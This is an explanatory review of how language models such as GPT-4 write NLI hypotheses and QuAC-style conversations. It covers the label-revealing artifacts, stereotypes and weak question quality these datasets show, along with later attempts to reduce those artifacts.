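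## SNLI hypotheses rewritten by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral

GPT-2 wrote acceptable sets of SNLI hypotheses in two of 500 attempts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to four chat models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and PaLM 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate and matched the crowdworkers. But all four models repeated themselves much more than the crowdworkers had, so a program could usually predict a hypothesis's label without the caption.

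The prompt began with the text of the page that SNLI's workers had seen. Proebsting and Poliak then asked for the three hypotheses in JSON and showed the expected output for the caption about two dogs. The prompt therefore included SNLI's sample answers twice, the second time as a complete set of three. Efrat and Levy's prompt for GPT-2 never showed a complete set, so their version of the task was probably a little harder.

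Each model wrote three hypotheses per caption for a third of the captions in SNLI's training set and for the captions in its evaluation set. This gave 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model. Proebsting and Poliak compared these pairs with a matching part of SNLI. They generated the hypotheses using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 90% and a temperature of 0.75. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and values below 1 make its text more predictable.

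### Accuracy by label

To check validity, Proebsting and Poliak sampled 100 captions, read the 300 resulting pairs from each source and recorded how often they agreed with the intended label.

| Source | All pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| SNLI crowdworkers | 92.7% | 87% | 95% | 96% |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 73% | 98% | 98% |
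| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 70% | 91% | 90% |
| PaLM 2 | 77.0% | 62% | 90% | 79% |

GPT-4's lead over the crowdworkers is five pairs out of 300, which could easily be chance. Proebsting and Poliak dropped PaLM 2 from the rest of the study because they agreed with less than 80% of its labels.

Entailment was the hardest label for every source, including the crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak dropped three older or smaller models with public training data because they failed to write accurate entailed hypotheses in early trials. A single added detail can mean that a hypothesis is no longer entailed. For example, a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness does not entail "Two friends are outdoors", because the women may not be friends.

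Later work on financial text often found this kind of error. For *FinNLI*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 write hypotheses for sentences from company reports and earnings calls, and three finance experts labelled each pair. The experts' majority label matched the intended one for 89% of GPT-4's contradictions and 81% of its neutral hypotheses, but only 54% of its entailments. Many of the failed entailments added information not in the premise, so the experts labelled them neutral. Llama 3.1 did better on entailment (75%) and worse on neutral (67%).

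These rates probably understate the models' accuracy because Magomere and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which an existing NLI program disagreed with the intended label. The experts changed the label of 47% of those pairs, compared with 14% of the pairs on which the program agreed. Revising the prompt after expert feedback raised GPT-4's overall match from 65% to 76%.

The result for mathematical text was closer to the SNLI one. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write hypotheses based on sentences from category theory abstracts. Mathematicians agreed with 74 of the 89 labels they checked, or 83%. They agreed with each other on 80, so some of the remaining pairs were open to interpretation.

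### Whether the models copied SNLI

SNLI has been on the web since 2015, so the models may have seen it in training. If they had reproduced it, their accuracy would be poor evidence of their ability to write hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak therefore measured how many words each model's hypothesis shared with the crowdworker's hypothesis for the same caption and label. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both sentences divided by the number of distinct words across the two. It is 0 if the sentences share no words and 1 if they use the same set of words.

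For the two hikers, SNLI's entailed hypothesis is "There are two women outdoors" and GPT-4's is "People are outdoors". They share "are" and "outdoors" and contain six distinct words in total, so their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The average similarity was 0.19 for Llama 2, 0.20 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Mistral, which rules out large-scale copying.

Reviewers of the study pointed out that a paraphrase could still score low. Proebsting and Poliak responded that they had looked through thousands of examples and found that the models' hypotheses differed from SNLI's in content as well as wording. That is reasonable evidence that the models weren't paraphrasing individual SNLI sentences, but they could still have learned the crowdworkers' habits from the corpus and applied them to new captions. Testing this would require access to the models' training data, which is why Proebsting and Poliak had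 wanted to include models whose training data is public.

### Predicting the label without the premise

One check for artifacts uses a hypothesis-only classifier. Researchers train a program on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises, and then count how often it predicts the right label for new hypotheses.

Proebsting and Poliak used two such classifiers. The simpler one, Naive Bayes, ignores word order. It first counts how often each word appears in the training hypotheses under each label. For a new hypothesis, it calculates a score for each label and picks the highest:

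score(label) = p(label) × p(first word | label) × p(second word | label) × …

Here p(label) is the label's share of the training data, and p(word | label) is how common the word is among hypotheses with that label. The second classifier was BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Proebsting and Poliak trained it further on the hypotheses and labels. BERT can also use word order and combinations of words.

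Labeling a hypothesis without the caption that serves as its premise should be nearly impossible. "The man is outdoors" is an entailment if the caption describes a man skiing, neutral if it describes a man laughing, and a contradiction if it describes a man in a bathtub at home. Each model wrote one hypothesis per label for every caption, so a classifier that sees only the hypotheses and is right much more than a third of the time must be picking up artifacts in the wording.

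Even a careful writer would leave some clues to the label, because vague sentences follow from more captions than specific ones do. "A person is outdoors", for example, is more likely to be an entailment than "A surgeon is repairing a canoe". A score slightly above 33% is therefore no cause for concern, and it is more useful to compare the score with that of the human dataset.

The BERT classifier was right 72% of the time on SNLI, 86% on Mistral's hypotheses, 91% on Llama 2's and 96% on GPT-4's. GPT-4's hypotheses were thus the most accurate and also the most predictable.

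The classifiers also worked on datasets other than the one used to train them. The table gives BERT's accuracy for each combination.

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

In the top row, a classifier that had learned only the crowdworkers' habits predicted 88% of GPT-4's labels correctly, a higher share than for the crowdworkers' own labels. GPT-4 seems to follow many of the same habits, but more consistently.

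Proebsting and Poliak also observe that classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, and suggest that the models may share biases. The table gives only weak support for this. SNLI is the hardest dataset for every classifier trained on other data, but that could be because crowdworkers write more varied sentences. And the classifier trained on human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than the classifiers trained on Llama 2's and Mistral's.

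Proebsting and Poliak ranked words with a chi-squared test, which measures how far a word's distribution across the labels departs from chance. They then trained Naive Bayes classifiers that could use only the top words. With just ten words, the classifiers exceeded 60% accuracy on all three models' datasets but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

### Give-away words

To find the words responsible, Proebsting and Poliak calculated how often each word appears under a given label:

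p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

They called a word a give-away if this probability was at least 0.8. The word "swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, and its probability for contradiction is 0.92. About 15,000 of those occurrences are in contradictions, so about a third of the 44,543 contradictions GPT-4 wrote contain the word. A program that labelled every hypothesis containing "swimming" a contradiction, and everything else an entailment, would be right about 44% of the time.

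The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. It contradicts nearly any caption, because most people in photographs are not swimming, and someone who is hiking, cooking or playing the guitar can't be swimming at the same time. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times in its dataset. Llama 2 relied less on one phrase, but its contradictions often included celebrities signing autographs.

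Crowdworkers relied on the same trick. Their most common give-away for contradiction is "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, but it occurs only 1,747 times in the matching part of SNLI, in about 3% of the contradictions. They also used swimming. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted two-word phrases in SNLI's full training set of about 550,000 pairs and found "swimming in" 1,844 times, 83% of them in contradictions. The phrase therefore appears in under 1% of SNLI's contradictions, while the longer phrase appears in over 22% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 seems to have taken up one of the crowdworkers' many formulas and used it more than 20 times as often. This may also help explain why the classifier trained on SNLI worked so well on GPT-4's text.

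The other labels show a similar pattern. In SNLI's entailments, Gururangan and colleagues found general nouns in place of specific ones and "some" or "at least" in place of exact numbers. In theirs, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to use "person", "people" and "activity". Crowdworkers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", while the models more often added a relationship or an intention, with words like "friends", "enjoying" and "practicing".

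The instructions for neutral hypotheses call for a caption that "might be" true, and Mistral often put that uncertainty into the sentence. Its hypotheses contain "may" 3,815 times and "could" 1,311 times, 98% of them under neutral. These words give away the label and also make it debatable. "The women are sisters" is neutral for the two hikers, but "The women may be sisters" is arguably true of them, and so an entailment. Llama 3.1 did the same with financial text, where Magomere and colleagues found that "may" was the word most strongly associated with a label.

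Length is another clue to the label in SNLI. According to Gururangan and colleagues, neutral hypotheses have a median length of nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. In 8.8% of entailments, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses, probably because workers tended to write entailments by dropping words from the caption.

### The effect of the examples in the instructions

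Some of the give-away words appear in the instructions' sample answers: "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Outdoors" gives away the entailment label in all three models' datasets, and "there" does so in GPT-4's and Mistral's. "Catch" gives away the neutral label in Llama 2's dataset, and "sitting" and "couch" each give away the contradiction label in Mistral's.

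Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models copied these words, since language models are known to repeat features of their prompts. The argument is convincing for "catch" and "couch", which are unusual enough that their appearance under the same label as in the example is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is weak for "the" and "to", which Proebsting and Poliak also mark as appearing in the prompt, because these words are so common. They count "Someone" as well, but the prompt has "Some puppies", not "Someone".

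Parmar and colleagues found that people also copy from examples when writing questions. Removing the examples cut the share of duration questions that used "how long" from 68% to 38%, and the share of questions in the second dataset that used its dominant pattern, "What is the name", from 32% to 8%. The number of different patterns roughly doubled for both datasets. The comparison was small, with ten graduate students in language processing writing the questions.

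The word "couch" allows a direct comparison between people and a model, because SNLI's crowdworkers and Mistral saw the same example. Mistral used the word about five times as often as the crowdworkers did (2,330 times versus 477), and both used it mostly in contradictions. GPT-4 and Llama 2 received the same prompt, but "couch" is not among their ten most frequent give-aways for contradiction, so the tendency to copy evidently varies between models.

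The examples also can't explain the largest artifacts, because the prompt mentions no swimming pools, benches or celebrities. Measuring how much the examples contribute would require running the models with the examples removed or replaced, as Parmar and colleagues did with people. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and leave such tests to future work. Removing the examples would probably reduce the copying, but a model could still repeat some other formula.

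### Gender stereotypes

In their 2025 paper, Proebsting and Poliak also looked for social stereotypes, which earlier researchers had found in SNLI. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word 1, word 2) = log [ p(word 1, word 2) / ( p(word 1) × p(word 2) ) ]

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of hypotheses contain "woman" and 1% contain "knitting". If the words were unrelated, 0.1% of hypotheses would contain both. If 0.5% actually do, the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. A PMI of zero means no association.

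For each dataset, Proebsting and Poliak listed the words with the highest PMI for terms such as "man" and "women", leaving out words already in the caption. In SNLI, the words listed for "woman" included "mascara", "lipstick" and "knitting". In GPT-4's hypotheses they included "oven", "baking", "bikini" and "heels", and in Mistral's "cradling", "sewing" and "baby". The words listed for "man" or "men" included "mowing", "suit" and "football" for GPT-4, "golf" and "basketball" for Llama 2, and "boxing" and "fighting" for Mistral. Replacing the crowdworkers therefore did not remove the association of women with appearance and the home, or of men with work, sport and violence.

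There were exceptions. When the caption mentioned a woman, Llama 2 and Mistral were unusually likely to use "scientist" in the entailed hypothesis, and GPT-4 was unusually likely to use "businesswoman" in the neutral one. Contradictions sometimes reversed the stereotype, for instance by putting women in suits at a business meeting, but this may not be progress. A model prompted to write a false description of some women may produce a business meeting because it treats the combination as unlikely.

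The method is good at finding associations but poor at measuring how serious they are. PMI tends to favour rare words, and Proebsting and Poliak required a pair of words to occur together only three times. None of the ten words listed for "man" in SNLI passed their significance test, whereas most of those for GPT-4 did. That may partly reflect GPT-4's repetitiveness, since a phrase that occurs hundreds of times passes such a test more easily. Some associations are also accurate, such as "beard" and "shaving" with "man". The lists therefore support the conclusion that both kinds of dataset contain gender stereotypes, but they don't show which is worse.

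The results for race and age were unclear. Most racial and ethnic terms were associated with uninformative words such as "is" and "the", and age terms were associated largely with their synonyms and antonyms. The models' hypotheses mentioned race much less often than the crowdworkers' did, so there was less text in which a stereotype could appear.

### Three models against thousands of workers

About 2,500 people wrote SNLI, while a single model wrote each of the other datasets. This alone may explain some of the difference in variety. If each worker relied on a different formula, the combined corpus would look varied even though each worker was repetitive. A fairer test of the model as a writer would compare it with a single worker who wrote thousands of hypotheses. But the existing comparison is the relevant one for dataset builders, because they would usually be replacing many crowdworkers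 with one or two models.

The models also had less opportunity than the crowdworkers to vary their work. SNLI's workers could ask the researchers questions, and its FAQ told them not to reuse the same sentence. The models did not receive this advice and could hardly have followed it, because each caption came in a separate prompt. GPT-4, for example, had no access to its earlier hypotheses, thousands of which placed people at a swimming pool. The low temperature and the sampling threshold reduced variety further, although Proebsting and Poliak did not test how much difference other settings would make.

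Finally, they analysed everything the models wrote, without filtering, to see what the models produce on their own. They recommend filtering for real datasets. The results thus describe what happens when someone pastes crowdworker instructions into a prompt and keeps all the output, not the best dataset these models could have produced.

### Whether trained models use the shortcut

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a program could predict the labels without the premises, but not that an ordinary NLI model, which receives both sentences, ignores the premise.

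Gururangan and colleagues had suspected that such models rely on the shortcut. They split SNLI's test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. Three leading NLI models of the time scored between 92% and 93% on the easy items but only 69% to 73% on the hard ones. This gap suggests that the models relied on the shortcut, but the easy items may also be easier for a model that uses the premise properly.

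Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, devised a more direct test. They took SNLI items that a simple classifier could get right, mostly through clues in the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks an ox in a green field, so the hypothesis is a contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is an entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old answer.

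They tried this on RoBERTa trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. It gave the new, correct label for about 73% of 300 edited items, so it was clearly using the premise. It did worst when the label changed from neutral to entailment, with 42% correct. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only score is a warning sign rather than proof that models take the shortcut. However, a later study of more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), concluded that models with access to the full input may still rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

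Proebsting and Poliak cite Srikanth and Rudinger's result as a limit on their own, but that limit may apply less to model-written data than to SNLI. In Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment, RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone and 91% with the premises, a gain of 21 points. On GPT-4's data, the hypotheses alone are enough for 96%, so the premises can add at most four points. Training on that data would do little to make a model learn the relation between the two sentences. The data is also a poor test of inference, because a program can score 96% on it without the premises.

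Synthetic pairs can still make good training data if their builders aim for variety. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) generated 685,000 pairs covering many subjects and text lengths. They trained models on these pairs and tested them on TRUE, a benchmark not included in the training data. A small model trained on their pairs scored about 7% higher on average than one trained on the best alternative dataset, though the gain was smaller for a large model.

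### Filters, bans and rewritten premises

Several researchers have since tried to remove such artifacts, either with newer models or by changing the procedure.

Magomere and colleagues first tried to increase variety by prompting the model with a random role, such as financial analyst or reporter, and a random style, such as news or social media. They then filtered out items that strengthen the link between a label and a superficial feature, such as a particular word, the length of the hypothesis or its overlap with the premise. They measured each link with a z-score, which grows as the link departs further from chance. Filtering reduced the score for "might" and the neutral label from 56.75 to 25.82, which is still well above chance, and some links between entailment and word overlap remained even stronger.

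Román Jaimes repaired SNLI itself by changing the premises and keeping the hypotheses. For each pair that contained a give-away phrase, GPT-5 mini made a small edit to the premise so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it edited the premise to move two boys on a trampoline indoors, which turned an entailment into a contradiction. GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each new pair, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both models accepted.

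The resulting test set contains both versions of each pair, so every hypothesis appears under two labels and can no longer be used on its own to tell which is right. The probability of contradiction given "nobody is" fell from 1.00 to 0.50. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 61.6% on SNLI and 49.3% on the new set, where always choosing the most common label would score 41.7%.

The new set also gives some evidence about the shortcut. A small NLI model trained on SNLI got 81.6% of the individual items right, but both versions right for only 63.5% of the pairs. After further training on a mixture of rewritten and original pairs, it got both right for 81.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell by only one point. Errors in the synthetic labels may explain part of the initial gap, but the improvement suggests that the model had been relying too heavily on the hypothesis.

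Another option is to keep the dataset and change the training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to examples whose labels a hypothesis-only model can already predict. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points. The small effect is unsurprising because SNLI's test items contain the same clues as its training items, so using those clues doesn't hurt a model's test score.

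The most recent of these attempts shows that a much newer model does not avoid the problem by itself. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, used GPT-5.2 to write hypotheses about Southeast Asian culture in English and eight regional languages. Their prompt tried to rule out known faults of SNLI. The three hypotheses for a premise could differ in length by at most four words. Contradictions could not depend on adding "not", entailments could not just swap a specific noun for a general one, and neutral hypotheses could not contain "might" or "possibly". In a pilot, Chomphooyod and colleagues still found frequent words tied to particular labels, and banned those words too.

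Gururangan and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that banning a word from one label can make it a clue to the others. If a builder removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word is left mostly in the other two labels and suggests that the answer is not contradiction. One of the rules for GPT-5.2 carries this risk because it bans words such as "all" and "always" from neutral hypotheses and contradictions but not from entailments. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing such words across the labels instead, and Román Jaimes did so.

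Chomphooyod and colleagues then ran a simple word-based classifier and DeBERTa-v3, a strong NLI model, on every pair. They kept only the pairs that both models misclassified and had GPT-5.2 rewrite the rest. In the first round, 2.07% of 23,712 candidates passed, and each of three further rounds added between 0.8% and 1.3%.

That pass rate understates the quality of GPT-5.2's writing. DeBERTa-v3 reads the premise as well as the hypothesis, so it can label a good item correctly by making the right inference, and the filter then rejects that item. The filter also favours mislabelled items, because a model that answers them correctly is scored as wrong. Careful human checking is therefore especially important after this kind of filtering. Chomphooyod and colleagues had 27 annotators from the eight countries review the data, and the annotators changed 8.89% of the labels.

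## QuAC conversations between two copies of GPT-4

SNLI's captions are independent of one another, so a model can write each set of hypotheses from a single prompt. QuAC (Question Answering in Context) instead consists of conversations between a crowdworker who asks questions and one who answers them, and a question often makes sense only after the earlier answers. In 2023, researchers gave both jobs to GPT-4. Human judges preferred its answers to the crowdworkers', but the evidence that it also asked better questions is much weaker.

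### The human student and teacher

*QuAC* (Choi, He et al., 2018) paired up Mechanical Turk workers to discuss one section of a Wikipedia article, usually about a person. One worker, the student, saw only the section's title and the article's first paragraph, and tried to learn as much as possible about the hidden section. The other, the teacher, could read the section and answered by selecting a continuous stretch of at most 30 tokens (roughly 30 words) from it. The limit kept teachers from revealing the whole section at once. Teachers could also mark a question as having no answer, add a yes or no, and advise the student whether to follow up.

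In one conversation, the student asked about the origin of Daffy Duck and learned that he first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*. The student then asked what he was like in that episode and whether he was the star. Told that he was not, the student asked, "Who was the star?", and the teacher found no answer in the section. That last question is hard to understand without the earlier ones. In a sample of 100 questions, 86% depended on context in some way, and 54% were open-ended rather than requests for a specific fact.

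A conversation ended after twelve answered questions, after three unanswerable ones, or when either worker chose to stop. Workers earned more the longer they continued, and each question cost $0.33 on average. The full dataset has 98,407 questions in 13,594 conversations, an average of 7.2 per conversation, and 20.2% of the questions have no answer.

Choi and colleagues required copied answers because they are easier to score than free text. But two people can choose different stretches of a section that answer an open-ended question equally well, so they scored answers by overlap using a measure called F1:

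F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the new answer that also appear in the recorded one, and recall is the share of words in the recorded answer that also appear in the new one. If the recorded answer has ten words and the new one has twelve, and they share eight, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. Crowdworkers' answers had an F1 of about 75 out of 100 when compared with other workers' answers, even though each answer was scored against its closest match among several.

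### Two prompts and a set of checks

In *Let the LLMs Talk*, Abbasiantaeb, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gave one copy of GPT-4 the student's instructions and another the teacher's. Neither prompt included sample conversations. As in QuAC, only the teacher received the text of the section. The researchers called the resulting dataset SimQuAC.

The student model began each turn by writing a question. A program checked that the output was a single question of no more than 25 words, and prompted the model again if it was not. The teacher model then had to answer by copying from the section, and the program checked that the copy was exact. QuAC's workers selected text on a page, so their copies were always exact, but a language model has to reproduce the text and may change a few words. If the copy was not exact, the program reminded the teacher model of the rule and asked again. After four failed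 attempts, it recorded the answer as "I cannot find the answer" and the conversation continued.

The rules differed from QuAC's in ways that affect the results. The teacher model could copy several separate stretches of text for each question and used an average of 1.32, while a human teacher could select only one. When a question went unanswered, the student model received an extra prompt that steered it towards questions answerable from the section, whereas human students had only the teacher's advice on whether to follow up.

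SimQuAC's 334 conversations also ended differently. They contain 4,005 questions, almost exactly twelve each. On average, 4.5 of the twelve had no answer, so the typical conversation continued well past the point where QuAC's rules would have stopped it.

### GPT-4 and crowdworkers on the same questions

To compare the teachers, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 359 questions that QuAC's human students had asked. Its answer was identical to the crowdworker's for 21.4% of the questions and did not overlap with it for 49.0%. This suggests much more disagreement than there was between crowdworkers, who had an F1 of 75, though the measures are not directly comparable because the crowdworkers' score uses the best of several matches.

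Human judges then compared the two answers to each question. GPT-4's was more correct for 38.6%, the crowdworker's was more correct for 11.3%, and the rest were tied. When the judges compared whole conversations, they preferred GPT-4's 87.7% of the time.

The second figure adds little to the first, although it looks far more decisive, because a moderate advantage on single answers is enough to produce a very large one on conversations. If a judge just counted which teacher gave the better answer more often over seven questions, and the questions were independent, the win rates above would put GPT-4 ahead in about 80% of conversations and behind in only 8%.

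The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rules may also have favoured GPT-4. In the two datasets, its answers averaged 28.2 words, compared with 15.3 for the crowdworkers, and a longer answer is more likely to contain what the student wanted. Allowing several stretches accounts for part of the difference, but at 1.32 stretches per answer, each still comes to about 21 words. GPT-4 may well have been the better teacher, but a fair test would hold it to one stretch of at most 30 tokens.

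Judges can also prefer a style of conversation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Generating Information-Seeking Conversations from Unlabeled Documents*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) simulated QuAC with smaller models they had trained on it. Mechanical Turk workers rated the simulated conversations as more adequate overall than the human ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated student repeating words from earlier answers, which made it seem more engaged. Human students asked briefly for new information and seemed less enthusiastic.

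GPT-4 failed to find an answer more often than the crowdworkers did, on 26% of the 359 questions compared with 16%. For 54 questions only GPT-4 reported no answer, for 18 only the crowdworker did, and for 41 both did.

Some of the 54 are probably real misses, but others may not be. The program recorded "I cannot find the answer" when GPT-4 repeatedly failed to copy the text exactly, even if it had found the right passage. A crowdworker's answer also doesn't prove that the section answered the question. Human teachers had a financial reason to find something to select, since a third unanswerable question ended the conversation and their pay. Choi and colleagues show a conversation about the Norman invasion of Ireland in which the teacher volunteered extra context to help a struggling student.

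### Coverage and the number of questions

The student cannot see the text and should try to find out as much of it as possible, so Abbasiantaeb and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the hidden section that a conversation's answers include. Coverage was 0.365 for SimQuAC and 0.238 for a comparable part of QuAC, and they concluded that GPT-4's questions covered more aspects of the topic.

The GPT-4 student also asked many more questions. The table gives the main figures for the two datasets. The averages per conversation and the last two rows are calculated from the other figures.

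| | QuAC | SimQuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 342 | 334 |
| Questions | 2,498 | 4,005 |
| Questions per conversation | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Answered questions | 2,062 (83%) | 2,517 (63%) |
| Answered questions per conversation | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Coverage | 0.238 | 0.365 |
| Coverage per question asked | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Coverage per answered question | 0.039 | 0.048 |

SimQuAC's coverage is 53% higher than QuAC's, but its conversations have 64% more questions, so each question reveals slightly less of the section than a human student's does. Each answered question reveals about 23% more, but the answers are 84% longer, and their length depends on the teacher. These differences don't suggest that GPT-4 was better at choosing what to ask.

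Dividing by the number of questions is a little unfair to SimQuAC, because later answers are more likely to repeat text from earlier ones. It would be better to cut each SimQuAC conversation off after seven questions, give both students the same teacher, and measure coverage again.

A later paper, *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used a different set-up and also found no advantage per question. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that they could see. GPT-4o then picked out the smallest set of sentences needed to answer each question. The models' questions needed between 26.6% and 30.4% of the sentences, compared with 31.1% for crowdworkers' questions from the HotpotQA dataset. HotpotQA is a demanding comparison because its workers had to write questions that combine several facts.

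The models spread their questions more evenly over the text than the crowdworkers, who concentrated on the beginning. The models also preferred questions that call for a description. Even after Zhang and colleagues shortened the answers to the models' questions as far as they could without lowering their quality ratings, the answers averaged 7 to 14 words, compared with about two for HotpotQA's. If GPT-4 had the same preference in SimQuAC, that preference may have lengthened the answers and so raised the coverage.

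The order of the questions is another way to compare students. Choi and colleagues divided each section into twelve equal parts and found that answers to early questions came mostly from the beginning and answers to later ones from the end. The fewest answers came from the middle. The next answer usually came from the same part as the previous one or from a neighbouring part. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the order of topics in the conversation with their order in the section. A value of 1 means that the conversation goes through the section from start to finish.

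This measure describes a student's behaviour, and a higher value is not necessarily better. Biographies are usually chronological, so a student who asks about childhood, then career, then death will score highly without seeing the text. A good follow-up question can lead back to an earlier paragraph and lower the score.

It may be more useful to measure what the student has learned. In *INTERACT* (2024), Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues had a student model question a teacher model about song lyrics, news articles, film plots and academic papers published after the models' training data ended. After each answer, the student took a nine-question quiz on the text, which only the teacher could see. When GPT-4o mini played both roles, the student scored 47.9% before asking anything and 73.7% after five questions. It scored 78.8% when it read a short lesson on the text instead of asking questions.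 The teacher, which had the full text, scored 90.1%.

The questions were clearly useful, but five of them taught the student less than a summary would have. Long answers that contain nothing important also earn no credit on a quiz. Kendapadi and colleagues used only models as students, so the scores don't show whether a crowdworker would have learned more from five questions.

### Why more questions went unanswered

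The GPT-4 teacher found no answer to 37% of the questions in SimQuAC, compared with 17% for the human teachers in the matching part of QuAC. On the 359 shared questions, which people had written, GPT-4 found no answer about ten percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did, so its behavior as a teacher seems to explain about half of the 20-point gap. The other half presumably comes from the GPT-4 student's questions, which were less likely to have answers in the sections, even though the prompts steered the student away from unanswerable questions.

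The length of the conversations may explain part of this second half. Choi and colleagues found that questions were more likely to be unanswerable later in a conversation, and SimQuAC's conversations were nearly five questions longer on average. A dataset needs some unanswered questions to test whether a model can recognise that a text has no answer, so they aren't necessarily a defect. But some of SimQuAC's "no answer" labels may be wrong, because GPT-4 either missed the answer or failed the copying check.

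Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also tested existing reading comprehension models on both datasets, but the mixed results do not show either one to be consistently harder. The scores are difficult to interpret because two features of SimQuAC could raise them even if its questions were just as hard as QuAC's. First, QuAC's scoring rules give full marks for a correct "no answer", so a program that always gave that response would score about 37 on SimQuAC and 17 on the matching part of QuAC. Second, SimQuAC's longer answers may be easier to find, since Choi and colleagues' best model had more trouble locating short ones.

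### Prompted and trained questioners

Kim and colleagues' simulation shows how much it matters to hide the text from the student, who asks the questions. In one version, a program chose an answer from the section, and a model that could see the section wrote a question to fit it. In the other, the student model saw only the background information and the conversation so far, and a second model looked for the answer. About 1% of the questions from the first version were unanswerable, compared with 19.7% from the second, which is close to the 17.3% in the human conversations.

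They then trained a reading model called Longformer on each kind of conversation and tested it on QuAC. It reached an F1 of 60.8 with the first version, 71.5 with the second and 72.3 with human conversations about the same documents. Simulated conversations were almost as useful for training as human ones, provided the questioner did not know the answers. However, Kim and colleagues had trained their questioner on thousands of human conversations from QuAC, while GPT-4 had only a prompt.

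Later studies suggest that a prompt alone rarely makes a model ask questions as people do. *AGENT-CQ* (2024) studied the questions a search system asks to clarify a request. Questions written by people averaged 9.7 words, while those from one GPT-based method averaged 23.5. In *NewsInterview* (2024), researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the transcript of a journalist's interview up to some point and had it write the next question. With every prompting method they tried, the model acknowledged what the interviewee had just said much less often than the journalists did.

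The most thorough comparison is *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026), which simulated people who look for information by talking to a search system. With an ordinary prompt, the model wrote polite requests that averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for the human messages. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart and measured its success by AUC, the probability that it rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

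The classifier's AUC was 0.88 for the ordinary prompt. Zerhoudi and colleagues tried asking for short messages, revising the prompt automatically over many rounds, and including real messages as examples. The examples reduced the average length to 12.3 words, but the AUC rose to 0.94. No prompt brought the AUC much below 0.85. Training a small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on human messages lowered it to 0.45. Three people who read whole conversations identified the prompted simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials, but the trained one in no more than 11.

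The difference also affected what the search system found. For one set of conversations, the human messages retrieved nothing relevant 86% of the time. In those same cases, the prompted simulator's messages found a relevant passage 57% of the time, and the trained simulator's messages did so 14% of the time. A developer who relied on the prompted simulator would think the system worked much better than it did. The human messages came from the organisers of a research competition rather than from ordinary users, so the exact figures may not apply to real searches.

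SimQuAC's task was different, so this is compatible with its finding that GPT-4's questions went unanswered more often than people's. A long, specific request gives a search engine more to match among millions of web passages, but a single Wikipedia section is less likely to contain the detail requested.

SimQuAC's limit of 25 words per question would have prevented the longest requests, but it is still nearly four times the average length of a QuAC question, 6.5 tokens. Zerhoudi and colleagues' results also suggest that a stricter limit would not have been enough to make the questions resemble a crowdworker's. Training does much better, but it requires human questions, so it can extend a crowdsourced dataset but not replace the crowdworkers.

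## COPA items and whether models can answer what they write

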